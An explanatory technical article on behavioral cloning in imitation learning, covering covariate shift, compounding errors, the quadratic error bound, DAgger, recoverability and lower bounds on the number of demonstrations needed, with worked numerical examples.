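# Compounding errors and covariate shift in behavioral cloning

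## Behavioral cloning and the shift in states it causes

Behavioral cloning trains a computer program to act by copying recordings of a person or another program doing a task. For example, while someone drives a car, plays a video game or guides a robot arm by remote control, a computer records the situation they face at each moment and what they do. A learning algorithm then fits a function that reproduces the recorded action from the recorded situation. Behavioral cloning is the simplest method in imitation learning, the branch of machine learning that teaches tasks through demonstrations. Engineers use it when a task is easier to demonstrate than to describe with rules or a scoring formula. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, gives the example of how firmly to grasp a wet cup.

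Behavioral cloning has a well-known weakness that appears only when the trained program acts on its own. Its actions then determine which situations it meets next, and those may be missing from the recorded data.

### States, actions and rewards

The standard terms come from the theory of sequential decisions. A *state* is the situation at one moment, such as a car's position and speed, or just the latest camera image. Strictly, an image is a partial observation of the state, and the difference matters in some later arguments. An *action* is what the driver or robot does in a state. A *policy*, written π, is a rule that gives an action for each state, or a probability for each possible action. An *episode* is one run of the task from start to finish, and its *horizon*, H, is the number of decisions in it. After each action the environment moves to a new state, which depends on the old state,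 the action, and often chance.

Each step also earns a *reward*, a number that measures how well things are going, and J(π) is the average total reward that policy π collects in an episode. The learner receives only states and actions during training, and we use the reward only afterwards, to measure how good the copy is. Foster, Block and Misra (2024) set the problem up this way in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* and add that the *demonstrator*, the person or program whose behavior the learner copies, need not be any good at the task. The aim is to do as well as the demonstrator. Many papers say "expert" instead, which implies a level of skill that the theory doesn't require.

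Training is ordinary supervised learning. The engineer splits the recorded episodes into pairs of state and action, shuffles them, and trains the policy to predict the demonstrator's action from the state. A loss function scores the predictions. For a continuous action such as a steering angle, the usual choice is the squared distance between the policy's angle and the demonstrator's. For a choice among a few buttons, it is the log loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the policy gave to the button the demonstrator pressed. The algorithm repeatedly adjusts the policy's parameters to lower the average loss. The policy does not control anything during this process.

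### Why the policy's own actions matter

Supervised learning assumes that the examples in training and in use are drawn independently from the same distribution. A photograph classifier satisfies this assumption, since mistaking a dog for a cat doesn't change the next photograph. But when a driving policy steers badly, it changes the next image it receives. Because the inputs depend on the policy, guarantees that assume fixed inputs no longer apply. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) starts from this problem.

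In a made-up example, a car travels at 20 meters per second down a straight lane, and a cloned policy sets the steering ten times a second from a camera image. The demonstrator stayed within about 20 centimeters of the lane's center, so every recorded image shows the lane markings in nearly the same place, and nearly every recorded action is to steer straight ahead or make a slight correction.

At some point the policy steers slightly wrong, perhaps because of glare, and leaves the car pointing half a degree to the left of the road's direction. At this speed, that carries the car about 17 centimeters to the left every second. If the policy keeps the wheel straight, as in most of its training pairs, the car is near the edge of the recorded band after one second and well outside it after two. The camera now shows the lane markings where no training image had them. Any driver would ease the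 wheel to the right, but the recordings contain no example of doing so from this position, so the fitting procedure did not constrain the policy's output for such an image.

That answer may be fine. Real drivers wobble, so the recordings contain small corrections, and a policy that has learned their trend may extend it a little further out. If it has not, the car continues to the left, the next image is even less like the recorded ones, and the errors become larger and more frequent as the car moves further from the recorded band. Cloning allows this drift, but it need not happen on every road or with every network.

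The shift in states can also happen without a gradual drift. Ross and colleagues trained a policy to play a version of the video game *Super Mario Bros.* using demonstrations from a near-perfect planning program. The planner always jumped over obstacles from a good distance. The cloned policy sometimes failed to jump in time and stopped right up against the obstacle. The recordings contained no examples of this position, and the policy often stayed stuck there. Recording more of the planner's play did not help, because the planner never got stuck.

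Researchers knew of the problem by the end of the 1980s. In *ALVINN*, Pomerleau described a neural network that steered a van at Carnegie Mellon University, and warned that anyone training it on a human driver would have to show it how to return to the road center after a mistake as well as how to drive accurately. When he later trained the network on a human driver, in *Rapidly Adapting Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation*, he attributed the lack of recovery examples to the driver's habit of keeping to the middle of the road, and supplied them by shifting and rotating copies of each camera image.

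### Errors on recorded states and errors in use

π* denotes the demonstrator's policy, and π̂ ("pi-hat") denotes the learned one. A *rollout* is an episode in which the learned policy chooses the actions and so determines which states come next.

The *training-distribution error*, ε, is the policy's average error per step at states that the demonstrator visits. When actions are discrete and the demonstrator always acts the same way in the same state, it is simply a rate of disagreement:

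ε = (1/H) · Σₕ P( π̂(sₕ) ≠ π*(sₕ) ), with the states s₁ … s_H taken from the demonstrator's episodes.

Engineers estimate ε on demonstrations held out from training. The *rollout gap* is J(π*) − J(π̂), the demonstrator's expected total reward minus the learned policy's. Users of the policy care about this gap, which depends on the states visited in rollouts.

*Covariate shift* is the difference between the states in the training data and the states that the learned policy visits in its rollouts. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti et al., 2026) defines it more generally as a mismatch between training data and deployment data, which other authors call "distribution shift." *Compounding error* is the growth of the rollout gap beyond the loss that the same per-step errors would cause in isolation. Authors often use the two terms as synonyms, but covariate shift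 is a change in the states and compounding error is a loss of reward, and a policy can have one without the other. For example, a cloned driver that always stays ten centimeters to the right of the demonstrator's path has permanently shifted its states but may lose no reward.

A small ε does not determine the size of the rollout gap. Suppose the car earns a reward of 1 for every step it spends in its lane and 0 otherwise, over a horizon of 1,000 steps, and the demonstrator never leaves the lane. Two cloned policies each have a 1% chance of making a mistake at every step in the lane, and each mistake takes the car out of the lane. The first policy steers back on the next step, so it loses about 10 points. The second never returns to the lane. It makes its first mistake after about 100 steps on average, so it loses about 900 points.

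Both policies have ε = 0.01. They behave differently only outside the lane, and those states have no weight in ε because the demonstrator never visits them. More held-out demonstrations would not distinguish the policies, since those recordings also stay in the lane. If ε is exactly zero, the policy agrees with the demonstrator in every state the demonstrator reaches, so it never reaches any other state. For any other value of ε, a bound on the gap must depend on the horizon, and in the worst case the gap grows with the square of the horizon.

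Held-out error can also be a poor guide to success on real robots, though for mixed reasons. Cowling (2026), in *Does Validation Loss Predict Real-Robot Success?*, trained four kinds of policy on between 12 and 200 demonstrations of one task, in which a low-cost robot arm picks up a green ball and drops it in a basket. He compared the policies' errors on 25 held-out demonstrations with their success in 930 rollouts. Within each kind of policy, lower held-out error went with more successes, but no more strongly than the number of training demonstrations alone would predict. Across kinds, the ranking by held-out error was nearly the reverse of the ranking by success. The policy with the lowest held-out error succeeded in 3 of its 110 rollouts.

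The arm never left its resting position in 96% of that policy's rollouts. Held-out demonstrations cannot contain this failure, because the demonstrator always moved eventually. The recordings began with a short idle stretch, and the policy probably copied it by keeping still, receiving the same image again, and keeping still again. When Cowling cut the idle stretch from the training data, success in matched runs rose from 2 of 40 rollouts to 34 of 70, while the held-out error looked slightly worse. As in the lane example, the failure came from feedback between outputs and inputs, but the arm was stuck from the first step, without small errors building up.

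Cowling notes that the inverted ranking is partly due to how he scored the policies. He measured some over the next 24 actions and others over the next 100, and actions further ahead are harder to predict. Two of the policies can be compared more directly because both predicted 50 actions ahead. With 200 demonstrations, their held-out errors were almost equal (4.98 and 5.11), but one succeeded in 38% of rollouts and the other in 73%. Nearly all of the difference came from rollouts in which the arm never started. Once the arm started, the two succeeded about equally often, and held-out error predicted the weaker policy's success well. Held-out error is therefore still informative about a policy that stays near the demonstrated states. Cowling's single-author study covers one task on one arm, so the exact percentages probably don't generalize far.

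### Interactive imitation

If the recordings lack the states that the learner reaches, one remedy is to record those states too. This is *interactive imitation*, and its standard algorithm is DAgger (Dataset Aggregation), which Ross and colleagues introduced. DAgger first trains a policy by ordinary cloning. The policy then runs in the environment, and the demonstrator labels each state it reached with the action they would have taken there. The algorithm adds these pairs to all the earlier ones, trains a new policy on the whole dataset, and repeats the cycle. At the end, it returns the policy that did best in validation. In the early rounds, the demonstrator can take over at randomly chosen steps so that a poor first policy does not fill the dataset with useless states. Over time, the training data comes to include the states that the policy itself brings about, including recoveries. DAgger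 requires a demonstrator who is available throughout training and can name the right action in situations they did not create, as well as an environment where an unfinished policy can run safely. Many projects have neither, so much research studies how well plain cloning can do, usually comparing it with DAgger.

### Other reasons why a cloned policy fails

A bad rollout does not prove that errors compounded. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (Santana, 2025) lists many reasons a learned policy may depart from its demonstrator, including a network too small for the task, too few demonstrations, noisy sensors, delayed controls and demonstrators who overshoot their turns. Most of these explain why a policy makes a first error, whereas compounding concerns the effects of that error later in the rollout. Demonstrators who overshoot are a separate problem, because a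 policy that copies their driving perfectly may collect little reward and still have a rollout gap of zero.

Two other causes of failure are easy to confuse with compounding errors. One is underfitting, where training stopped too early or went badly, and the policy does not reproduce even the recorded actions that it could have reproduced. More or better training fixes this. The other is that no policy in the set under consideration matches the demonstrator. Theorists call such a set *misspecified*, and call it *realizable* if it does contain the demonstrator's policy. Suppose that at a fork in the road the demonstrator goes left on half the days and right on the other half. A network that outputs one steering angle and is trained with squared loss does best by outputting the average, which points between the two roads. No amount of data or training changes that. *Physical AI* lists this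 averaging of distinct strategies separately from both fitting errors and policy-induced shift, and advises engineers to find the particular cause of a failed imitation before blaming supervised learning itself.

Underfitting and misspecification both cause high error at the demonstrator's own states, whereas compounding can occur even when that error is low. A policy that has memorized too few demonstrations has low error on those but high error on held-out ones. If the held-out error is low and the rollouts are still poor, the direct check is to have the demonstrator label states from the policy's own rollouts and to measure the policy's error there. If that error is much higher than ε, the policy is failing on states that its own actions led to.

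The kart-racing experiment of Ross and colleagues gives another check, because it trained the same kind of policy on data from better-chosen states. A person steered a kart around a track floating in space, and the learner was a linear function of the pixels in a 25-by-19 image, which set the steering five times a second. The policy cloned from the person's laps kept falling off the track, and more laps didn't help because they were nearly identical and none showed a recovery. DAgger used the same linear function and collected one lap of data per round, and after 15 rounds its policy never fell off. A linear function surely cannot match a human driver exactly, so the set of policies was misspecified in the strict sense, but it did contain a policy that stays on the track. Cloning failed to find that policy because of which states the data covered.

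The benefit of such data depends on how much the policy's actions affect its next input. In another DAgger experiment, a program read handwritten words one letter at a time, using its guess at the previous letter as a clue to the next. Training with the previous letter always correct, the counterpart of cloning, gave 83.6% accuracy per letter, and DAgger raised this to 85.5%. A program that read each letter on its own reached 82%. In the handwriting task, a wrong guess changes only one clue and leaves the image of the next letter unchanged, whereas in the kart game the steering affects every pixel of the next image.

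## The quadratic error bound and when it is tight

As the two lane-keeping policies showed, a guarantee that uses only the error rate ε has to allow for a policy that never recovers from a mistake. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, proved one that grows with the square of the horizon. For rewards between 0 and 1 per step and a demonstrator who always acts the same way in the same state, it is

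J(π*) − J(π̂) ≤ εH².

### Counting from the first error

Suppose the demonstrator and the learned policy start in the same state and face the same chance events. They visit the same states and collect the same rewards until the first step where they choose different actions. Up to that step, the learned policy is in states that the demonstrator visits, so ε limits how often this first disagreement happens. Afterwards, ε implies nothing about the learned policy's behavior, and at worst it earns nothing for the rest of the episode while the demonstrator earns 1 per step.

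The chance that the learner and the expert disagree at some step is at most the sum of the error rates at the individual steps, which is εH. An episode with a disagreement loses at most H points, so the expected loss is at most εH². One factor of H comes from the number of steps at which the first error can occur, and the other from the number of steps it can affect.

Syed and Schapire, in *A Reduction from Apprenticeship Learning to Classification*, independently gave a similar proof that divides episodes into those where the two policies agree at every step and those where they disagree at least once. Episodes with a disagreement make up at most a fraction εH of the demonstrator's episodes, and each has a return of at most H. The proof uses no property of the environment or the training method, so the bound holds for any policy with error rate ε, whether or not it was trained by cloning.

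If the errors are spread evenly over the episode, the bound is about twice as large as it needs to be, because a first error comes halfway through on average. The exact figure is easy to calculate for a policy that errs with probability ε at each step and earns nothing from its first error onward. It earns the reward of step t only if it has made no error in steps 1 to t, which has probability (1−ε)^t. Adding these up over the episode and subtracting from H gives

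expected lost steps = H − (1−ε)(1−(1−ε)^H)/ε.

*Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues, 2020) explains the bound informally with an equivalent sum over the time of the first error. The table compares this loss with the bound and with the loss from errors that each affect only one step.

| Horizon H | Error rate ε | Lost steps if errors stand alone (εH) | Lost steps if the first error is final | Bound (εH², at most H) |
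|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.001 | 0.1 | 4.9 | 10 |
| 200 | 0.001 | 0.2 | 18.8 | 40 |
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 1 | 368 | 1,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.00001 | 0.01 | 5.0 | 10 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 1 | 37 | 100 |
| 1,000 | 0.01 | 10 | 901 | 1,000 |

With a horizon of H = 100 steps and a per-step error rate of ε = 0.001, about 9.5% of episodes contain an error, and those episodes lose 51 steps on average. The average loss over all episodes is therefore about 5 steps. Doubling the horizon nearly quadruples this average, and keeping it at 5 steps on a task ten times as long requires an error rate a hundred times lower.

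The loss grows quadratically only while εH is well below 1, when most episodes contain no error. Once εH is well above 1, nearly every episode contains an error and the loss approaches H. A driving policy that makes ten decisions per second and errs once in a thousand leaves the quadratic stage within two minutes if it cannot recover from its errors.

### Three states that attain the bound

The bound holds with equality in a small environment with three states: a fork, a road and a ditch. Each episode starts at the fork, where going left leads to the road and going right leads to the ditch. Neither the road nor the ditch has an exit. A step earns 1 point if the policy goes left at the fork or is on the road, and 0 otherwise. The demonstrator always goes left and collects H points.

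Suppose a policy goes right at the fork with probability εH and copies the demonstrator perfectly on the road. A demonstrated episode has one step at the fork and H − 1 on the road, so the policy's average error is εH divided by H, or ε. With probability εH it ends up in the ditch and loses all H points, so the rollout gap is exactly εH². For H = 100 and ε = 0.001, the policy takes the wrong turn in one episode out of ten and loses an average of 10 points per episode. Ross and colleagues, who count costs instead of rewards and write T for the horizon, report that Ross and Bagnell's example has a total cost of (1−εT)J(π*) + T²ε. The fork example gives the same formula if a step's cost is 1 minus its reward.

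The example needs εH to be at most 1 because εH is a probability. It also puts every error at the first step, where an error causes the most loss. Spreading the same errors evenly would give the loss in the table's fourth column, which is about half as large but still quadratic. The more important assumption is that one error loses a full point at every remaining step.

A cloned policy can lose that much even when it could recover. Suppose that going right in the ditch leads back to the road, and that the demonstrator would go right immediately. A policy trained only on the demonstrator's episodes has no data from the ditch and may go left there until the episode ends. The gap is again εH², but a demonstrator can now fix the problem by labeling the ditch state, as in DAgger. In the original version, only a better choice at the fork helps. The bound does not depend on whether recovery is possible,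 and it is too pessimistic for environments where mistakes are easy to correct.

In an older example, which Ross and colleagues credit to Kääriäinen (2006), a program recovers from a mistake only by accident. It predicts a sequence one output at a time, using the correct previous output as input during training but its own previous output in use. With an error rate of ε in training, it makes on average T/2 − (1−(1−2ε)^(T+1))/(4ε) + 1/2 mistakes over T outputs. This formula applies to yes-or-no outputs when one slip makes all later outputs wrong until a second slip cancels it. For T = 100, it gives 4.7 mistakes at ε = 0.001 and 28.7 at ε = 0.01, a little below the 4.9 and 37 of a policy that never recovers. For small ε, the number of mistakes still grows as T²ε.

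### A tight inequality and a lower bound

These examples show that the inequality is tight. For given ε and H, some policy in some environment reaches the bound or comes within a constant factor of it, so no one can prove a bound of smaller order from ε and H alone. The examples assume the policy's errors, so they don't show whether cloning would produce such a policy.

In the fork example, a single demonstration shows the correct action both at the fork and on the road, so cloning that copies both actions makes no errors. Rajaraman and colleagues made the same observation about Ross and Bagnell's example, where cloning has a gap of zero after one demonstration. A *lower bound for an algorithm* therefore states that, for a given number of demonstrations, there is an environment where that algorithm's gap is at least a certain size. A *lower bound for all algorithms* states that every algorithm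 has such an environment. Only the second kind shows that better use of the same data cannot remove the problem.

### How many demonstrations cloning needs

Rajaraman and colleagues proved an upper bound for cloning and a matching lower bound for all algorithms. They studied tasks with a finite number of states, |S|, in which the learner receives N complete demonstrations and knows nothing else about the environment. The demonstrator may act differently in the same state at different times, so the learned policy has a separate table of actions for each step. At each step, the cloned policy copies the recorded action in any state that a demonstration visited at that step, and it may take any action in the other states.

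When the demonstrator is deterministic, such a policy can err only in a state that is missing from the table for that step. A state that the demonstrator reaches at that step with probability p is missing from all N demonstrations with probability (1−p)^N, so it adds at most p(1−p)^N to the expected error. Common states are almost certain to be in the data, and very rare ones hardly ever matter. The worst case lies in between, at p = 1/(N+1), and even there the product is at most 4/(9N). Adding up over all states gives an average error rate of at most 4|S|/(9N), and the inequality of Ross and Bagnell turns this into

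expected gap ≤ 4|S|H²/(9N).

The bound does not depend on the number of available actions, because one visit to a state is enough to learn the expert's action there. For 50 states and a horizon of 100, about 44,000 demonstrations guarantee a gap of at most 5 points. Doubling the horizon requires four times as many demonstrations for the same guarantee.

The lower bound uses an environment in which missing data does far more harm than in the fork. It has a dead-end state without reward, one common state, and |S| − 2 rare states, each of which comes up with probability 1/(N+1) per step. In the common and rare states, the demonstrator's action leads to a new random draw from the same distribution, and any other action leads to the dead end for the rest of the episode. At a typical step, the learner has a probability of about 0.37(|S|−2)/N of drawing a rare state that is missing from the data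 for that step, where it must guess the correct action. Any algorithm therefore has an error rate of order |S|/N, and since it can't recover from an error, its expected gap is of order |S|H²/N. Up to a constant factor, then, no algorithm with the same data has a better worst case than cloning.

This result depends on the separate table for each step. If the demonstrator's action instead depends only on the state, and the learner knows this, then seeing a state once at any step is enough to learn the action there. A state missing from the data at step 40 may well appear at another step. Let q be the probability that an episode visits a given state at any time. The same calculation, with q in place of p, shows that a new episode visits some state absent from all N demonstrations with probability at most 4|S|/(9N). Such an episode loses at most H points, so the expected gap is at most 4|S|H/(9N),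 which is linear in H. In the example with 50 states, 444 demonstrations now give the guarantee that took 44,000 before.

Using a separate table for each time step means learning |S|H entries instead of |S|, which accounts for the extra factor of H. Separate tables suit a demonstrator whose actions depend on the time, such as a cook who adds salt in the third minute but not in the fifth, even though the pot looks the same. If the learner treats time as part of the state, the number of states grows by a factor of H and the quadratic result returns. A lane-keeping network that computes the steering from the camera image uses the same parameters at every step, so a lower bound built on separate tables does not apply to it. The εH² bound still holds there, but it is a poor guide to the number of demonstrations needed. Foster and colleagues later avoided the quadratic factor for much broader sets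 of policies by measuring the error with the log loss.

### Querying the demonstrator or knowing the environment

Rajaraman and colleagues also considered learners, such as DAgger, that receive no recordings. Instead, the learner acts in the environment for N episodes, and the demonstrator reveals what they would do at every state it reaches. The lower bound of order |S|H²/N still holds, because a learner that departs from the demonstrator's action in the environment with the dead end learns nothing more in that episode. A learner gets the most information by following the demonstrator at every step, which yields the same data as N recorded demonstrations.

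This worst-case result comes from an environment where the demonstrator could not recover from a mistake either. In the kart game, where DAgger helped, the driver could steer back from the edge of the track.

Knowing how the environment responds to actions helps even in the worst case. In robotics, an accurate simulator can provide this knowledge even when the reward is hard to write down. In the environment with the dead end, this knowledge is enough to solve the task. The demonstrations never enter the dead end, and the learner can tell from the transition probabilities that only one action avoids it, so it can work out the right action even in states missing from the demonstrations.

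For the general case with a deterministic demonstrator, Rajaraman and colleagues designed an algorithm called Mimic-MD, which randomly splits the demonstrations into two halves. In states that appear in the first half, the policy must copy the demonstrator. The algorithm uses the second half to decide what the policy does in other states. It counts how often each state-action pair occurs in the second-half episodes that reach a state missing from the first half. It then chooses the policy whose own frequencies in such episodes come closest to these. The algorithm is given the transition probabilities, so it can calculate a policy's frequencies without running the policy.

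The expected gap of Mimic-MD is at most of order |S|H^(3/2)/N, which improves on cloning by a factor of √H, or 10 for a horizon of 100. A second bound, of order H√(|S|/N), is linear in the horizon but shrinks more slowly with additional demonstrations. Cloning doesn't use the transition probabilities, so its worst-case gap in this setting is still of order |S|H²/N. The quadratic lower bound therefore applies only to cloning here, since Mimic-MD does better with the same information.

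Some loss is unavoidable even with known transitions. If the state never changes during an episode and only the demonstrator's action earns a reward, a learner that starts in an unrecorded state cannot tell which action that is. This gives a lower bound of order |S|H/N for all algorithms. In 2020, the bound for the best known method was larger by a factor of √H. Mimic-MD is also hard to compute exactly, because the frequencies are polynomials of degree H in the policy's action probabilities. Rajaraman and colleagues showed that an approximate solution adds only its own approximation error to the bound.

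### Demonstrators who vary their actions

The disagreement rate is a bad measure of error when the demonstrator sometimes goes left and sometimes right in the same state. If the demonstrator chooses by tossing a fair coin, a deterministic copy disagrees half the time, however good the copy is. For such demonstrators, Syed and Schapire proved a gap of at most 2√ε·H² for a deterministic copy. If the demonstrator is close to optimal, they improved this to 4εH³ plus the demonstrator's own shortfall from the best possible policy. A demonstrator who earns nearly the maximum can only be alternating between actions that are about equally good, so it matters little which of them the copy picks.

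Neither bound is very useful in practice for long tasks, because both exceed H, the largest possible loss, unless ε is below 1/(4H²). For a horizon of 100, that threshold is 0.000025.

Rajaraman and colleagues recovered the bound εH² by comparing the two policies' action probabilities instead of single actions. Their error measure is the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the probabilities that the policies give to each action. The learner's error in estimating these probabilities shrinks slowly, roughly as 1/√N. If the demonstrator goes left half the time, 100 visits might include 46 left turns, and the learner's estimate would be off by 4 percentage points.

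Such sampling errors do little harm on average, because another set of demonstrations would be just as likely to err in the other direction. Rajaraman and colleagues made this precise for a policy that plays each action as often as it appears in the data for that state, and picks an action at random in states without data. This policy also minimizes the log loss on the demonstrations. Its expected gap is at most of order |S|H² log(N)/N, so the bound for a varying demonstrator is at most a logarithmic factor larger than for a deterministic one.

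### Tasks without a fixed end

For tasks with no natural last step, theorists usually weight the reward at step t by γ^t, where the discount factor γ is slightly below 1. The quantity 1/(1−γ) then replaces the horizon. For γ = 0.99 it is 100, which is also the largest possible total discounted reward if each step earns at most 1.

Xu, Li and Yu (2019), in *On Value Discrepancy of Imitation Learning*, derived the corresponding bound by following the error through two stages. Let ε be the average total variation distance between the two policies at the demonstrator's states, with later steps weighted less. The state-action pairs that the learned policy produces can then differ from the demonstrator's by at most ε/(1−γ), because each wrong action also changes the states that come after it. Turning this difference into total reward brings in another factor of 1/(1−γ). For rewards of absolute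 size up to R, the result is

gap ≤ 2Rε/(1−γ)².

If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the factor 2R drops out and the bound is ε/(1−γ)².

The policy that never recovers from its first error shows that this bound is also tight for small ε. It earns the reward of a step only if it has made no error so far, and summing the discounted rewards gives a gap of ε/((1−γ)(1−γ+γε)). For γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.001, the gap is 9.1 and the bound is 10. If each error lost only the reward of its own step, the gap would be 0.1. With a fixed horizon of 100 steps, the gap is 4.9, a little over half as large. The discounted gap is larger because discounting is equivalent to ending the episode with probability 1−γ after each step, so the episode length varies around an average of 100, and the longest episodes lose the most reward.

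Xu and colleagues also analyzed generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), and their bound for it grows only as 1/(1−γ). Unlike cloning, GAIL needs to run the policy in the environment. It trains the policy to produce state-action pairs that a classifier cannot distinguish from the demonstrator's. The error in GAIL's bound is a different quantity from cloning's ε, so the two bounds alone do not show which method does better on a given task.

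The horizon that matters can be much shorter than the episode. *An Invitation to Imitation*, a chapter of the draft textbook *Modern Adaptive Control and Reinforcement Learning*, recommends treating it as an effective horizon, which may reflect the discount factor or how long the effects of a single mistake last. A driver who makes thousands of decisions in an hour but corrects each slip within a second has an effective horizon of about a second.

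## Recoverability and the cost of a single mistake

The εH² bound allows for the case where one wrong action loses the reward for the rest of the episode. In many tasks, a competent person taking over right after the mistake would lose only a step or two. The *recoverability* μ of a task is the largest loss of reward that one wrong action can cause if the demonstrator takes over immediately afterwards. A small μ means that mistakes are easy to correct.

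### A ditch with an exit and a ditch without one

Let Q*ₕ(s, a) stand for the average reward from step h to the end of the episode when the policy takes action a in state s at step h and the demonstrator makes every later decision. This is the demonstrator's *action value*. If a is the demonstrator's own action, it is what the demonstrator would earn from there. The recoverability is the largest shortfall from that amount:

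μ = max over all s, a and h of [ Q*ₕ(s, π*(s)) − Q*ₕ(s, a) ].

When each step's reward is between 0 and 1, μ is between 0 and H. Ross and colleagues used the recoverability condition, with u in place of μ, to analyze DAgger, and Foster and colleagues state it in the form above.

In the original fork environment, turning right at the first step leads to a ditch with no exit. Even a perfect demonstrator who took over there would earn nothing, so μ = H. In the version where going right in the ditch leads back to the road, a wrong first turn loses 2 points, one for the first step and one for the second, which the demonstrator spends getting out. Staying in the ditch one step longer than necessary loses 1 point, and on the road both actions have the same effect. So μ = 2, whether the episode lasts 100 steps or 10,000.

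Ross and colleagues also note that μ stays small when a demonstrator who takes over after a mistake returns, within a few steps, to roughly the states they would have been in without it. For example, if the remaining effect of a mistake shrinks by 10% at every step, μ is of the order of 10 however long the task is.

### The performance difference lemma

The *performance difference lemma* connects these single-mistake costs to the whole rollout gap. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2021), in *Of Moments and Matching*, credit it to Kakade and Langford (2002) and to Bagnell and colleagues (2003). For states s₁ … s_H taken from the learned policy's own rollouts,

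J(π*) − J(π̂) = Σₕ E[ Q*ₕ(sₕ, π*(sₕ)) − Q*ₕ(sₕ, π̂(sₕ)) ].

To see why, suppose the learned policy chooses the actions for the first t steps and the demonstrator chooses the rest. The average total reward is J(π*) when t = 0 and J(π̂) when t = H. Raising t by one changes a single decision, at a state the learned policy has reached, and the demonstrator still makes all the later ones. The reward lost by this change is the shortfall in action value at that state. Summing these losses over the H changes gives the lemma as an exact equality.

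We can check it on the ditch with an exit, for a cloned policy that turns right at the fork in 10% of episodes and then keeps going left in the ditch. With H = 100, its training-distribution error ε is 0.001. In an episode with a wrong turn, the policy loses 2 points at the first mistake and 1 point for a new mistake at each of steps 2 to 99. It loses nothing at the last step, where no more points can be gained. The total loss is 2 + 98 = 100 points, so the average over all episodes is 10, exactly εH².

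Recoverability limits the cost of each mistake, but not the number of mistakes a policy makes after it leaves the recorded states. This policy makes 99 mistakes in a row, each with a small cost, because the recordings contain no example of leaving the ditch.

Swamy and colleagues also use the lemma with the two policies exchanged. The states then come from the demonstrator's episodes, and the action values assume that the *learned* policy makes the later decisions. This version suits cloning because recordings supply the states. But the number of points a mistake loses now depends on how well the learned policy recovers. In the example, the wrong turn at the fork loses 100 points by this measure, and the demonstrator's μ of 2 does not affect the result.

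### The bound for DAgger

Suppose that a policy disagrees with the demonstrator on a fraction ε of the states in its *own* rollouts. The lemma then has on average Hε nonzero terms, each at most μ, so

J(π*) − J(π̂) ≤ μHε.

For H = 100, ε = 0.001 and μ = 2, the gap is at most 0.2 points. A cloned policy with the same error rate on the demonstrator's states can have a gap of up to 10 points. The ratio between the two bounds is H/μ, which is 50 here and falls to 1 in the ditch without an exit, where μ = H.

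The two bounds use ε for different quantities. The cloned policy in the example errs on 0.1% of the demonstrator's states but on 10% of its own, because in one episode out of ten it errs at all 100 steps. Papers don't always distinguish the two. *Feedback in Imitation Learning* (Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues, 2021) restates the quadratic theorem with the error measured on the learner's states, whereas the original uses the demonstrator's.

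DAgger collects labels on the states the learner visits to reduce its error there. Ross and colleagues proved that after on the order of μH rounds, up to logarithmic factors, at least one of its policies has a gap of at most μHε plus a constant. Here ε is the error of the best single policy on all the states collected over the rounds. The constant could easily exceed 0.2 points, so reaching a gap that small may take more rounds.

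The guarantee also has little value if no policy in the set can do well on the collected states. Swamy and colleagues simulated a drone flying through a forest, with a demonstrator who swerved sometimes left and sometimes right around trees. Although DAgger collected labels on the drone's own path, the policy it trained averaged the left and right swerves and steered the drone into the first tree.

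Some analyses avoid μ by measuring performance as the number of steps at which the learner and the demonstrator disagree. One wrong action then adds at most 1 to the total, because a demonstrator who takes over afterward agrees with their own policy, and the bound becomes Hε. However, this count can miss large losses in reward. A policy that turns into the ditch without an exit, and then does whatever the demonstrator would do there, loses 100 points but disagrees only once.

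### What interaction is worth

In *On the Value of Interaction and Function Approximation in Imitation Learning*, Rajaraman, Han and colleagues (2021) quantified how recoverability affects the number of episodes a learner needs. They used the setting of Rajaraman's 2020 analysis, with |S| states, a separate table of actions for each step and a deterministic demonstrator. After N episodes, an interactive learner can reduce its error on the states it visits to order |S|/N, so by the bound above its gap is at most of order μ|S|H/N.

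No interactive method can do better by more than a logarithmic factor. The proof takes the dead-end environment that Rajaraman and colleagues built in 2020 and multiplies every reward by μ/H, so falling into the dead end reduces the total reward by at most μ.

Without interaction, the worst-case gap is much larger. The 2021 paper adds a single exit to the dead end, an action that leads straight back, so that μ can be as small as 1. The demonstrator never enters the dead end, so the recordings don't show which action is the exit. For any algorithm that has only the recordings, there is such an environment where the expected gap is of order |S|H²/N. With 50 states, a horizon of 100, μ = 2 and 10,000 episodes, the formulas give a gap of 50 points without interaction and 1 point with it, before constant factors.

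The proof requires at least as many actions as steps, so that a learner cannot easily find the exit by trying actions at random. In the ditch with an exit, which has only two actions, a policy that chose at random wherever it had no data would get out after two steps on average, and its expected gap would be 0.3 points instead of 10. A neural network isn't guaranteed to get out, because it may output the same wrong action every time when it is far from the training data.

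The size of the advantage also depends on having a separate table for each step. The same paper studies a demonstrator who picks the action with the highest weighted sum of d known features. If the weights can differ from step to step, the bound for cloning is of order dH²/N, ignoring logarithms. If the weights are the same at every step, a method that learns from whole episodes without interaction achieves a bound of order dH/N. Foster and colleagues later showed, for much more general sets of policies, that interaction need not beat cloning with the log loss.

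### Three regimes of covariate shift

Interaction collects data where the learner goes, but the demonstrator may already have been there. Spencer and colleagues measure this by the largest ratio C between how often a state occurs in the learner's rollouts and how often it occurs in the demonstrator's episodes. If no state is more than C times as common for the learner, its error on its own states is at most Cε, where ε is now the error on the demonstrator's states. The lemma then gives

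J(π*) − J(π̂) ≤ min( CμHε, εH² ).

With H = 100, ε = 0.001, μ = 2 and C = 10, a cloned policy loses at most 2 points. When C is 50 or more, this bound is no better than the usual bound of 10.

Spencer and colleagues use C and the set of available policies to sort imitation problems into three regimes. In the *easy* regime, the set contains the demonstrator's policy, and enough data brings ε down to zero. In the *hard* regime, the set does not contain that policy, and the learner reaches states that the demonstrator never visits, so C is infinite. In the worst case, the learner must then query the demonstrator. In the intermediate *Goldilocks* regime, no available policy matches the demonstrator exactly, but the demonstrator at least occasionally visits every state that the learner reaches. Spencer and colleagues suspect that many real problems are in this regime.

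Their analysis assumes unlimited demonstrations, so it understates the difficulty of the easy regime. In Rajaraman's dead-end environments, a tabular learner can represent the demonstrator's policy exactly, but the performance gap after a finite number of episodes is still quadratic in H.

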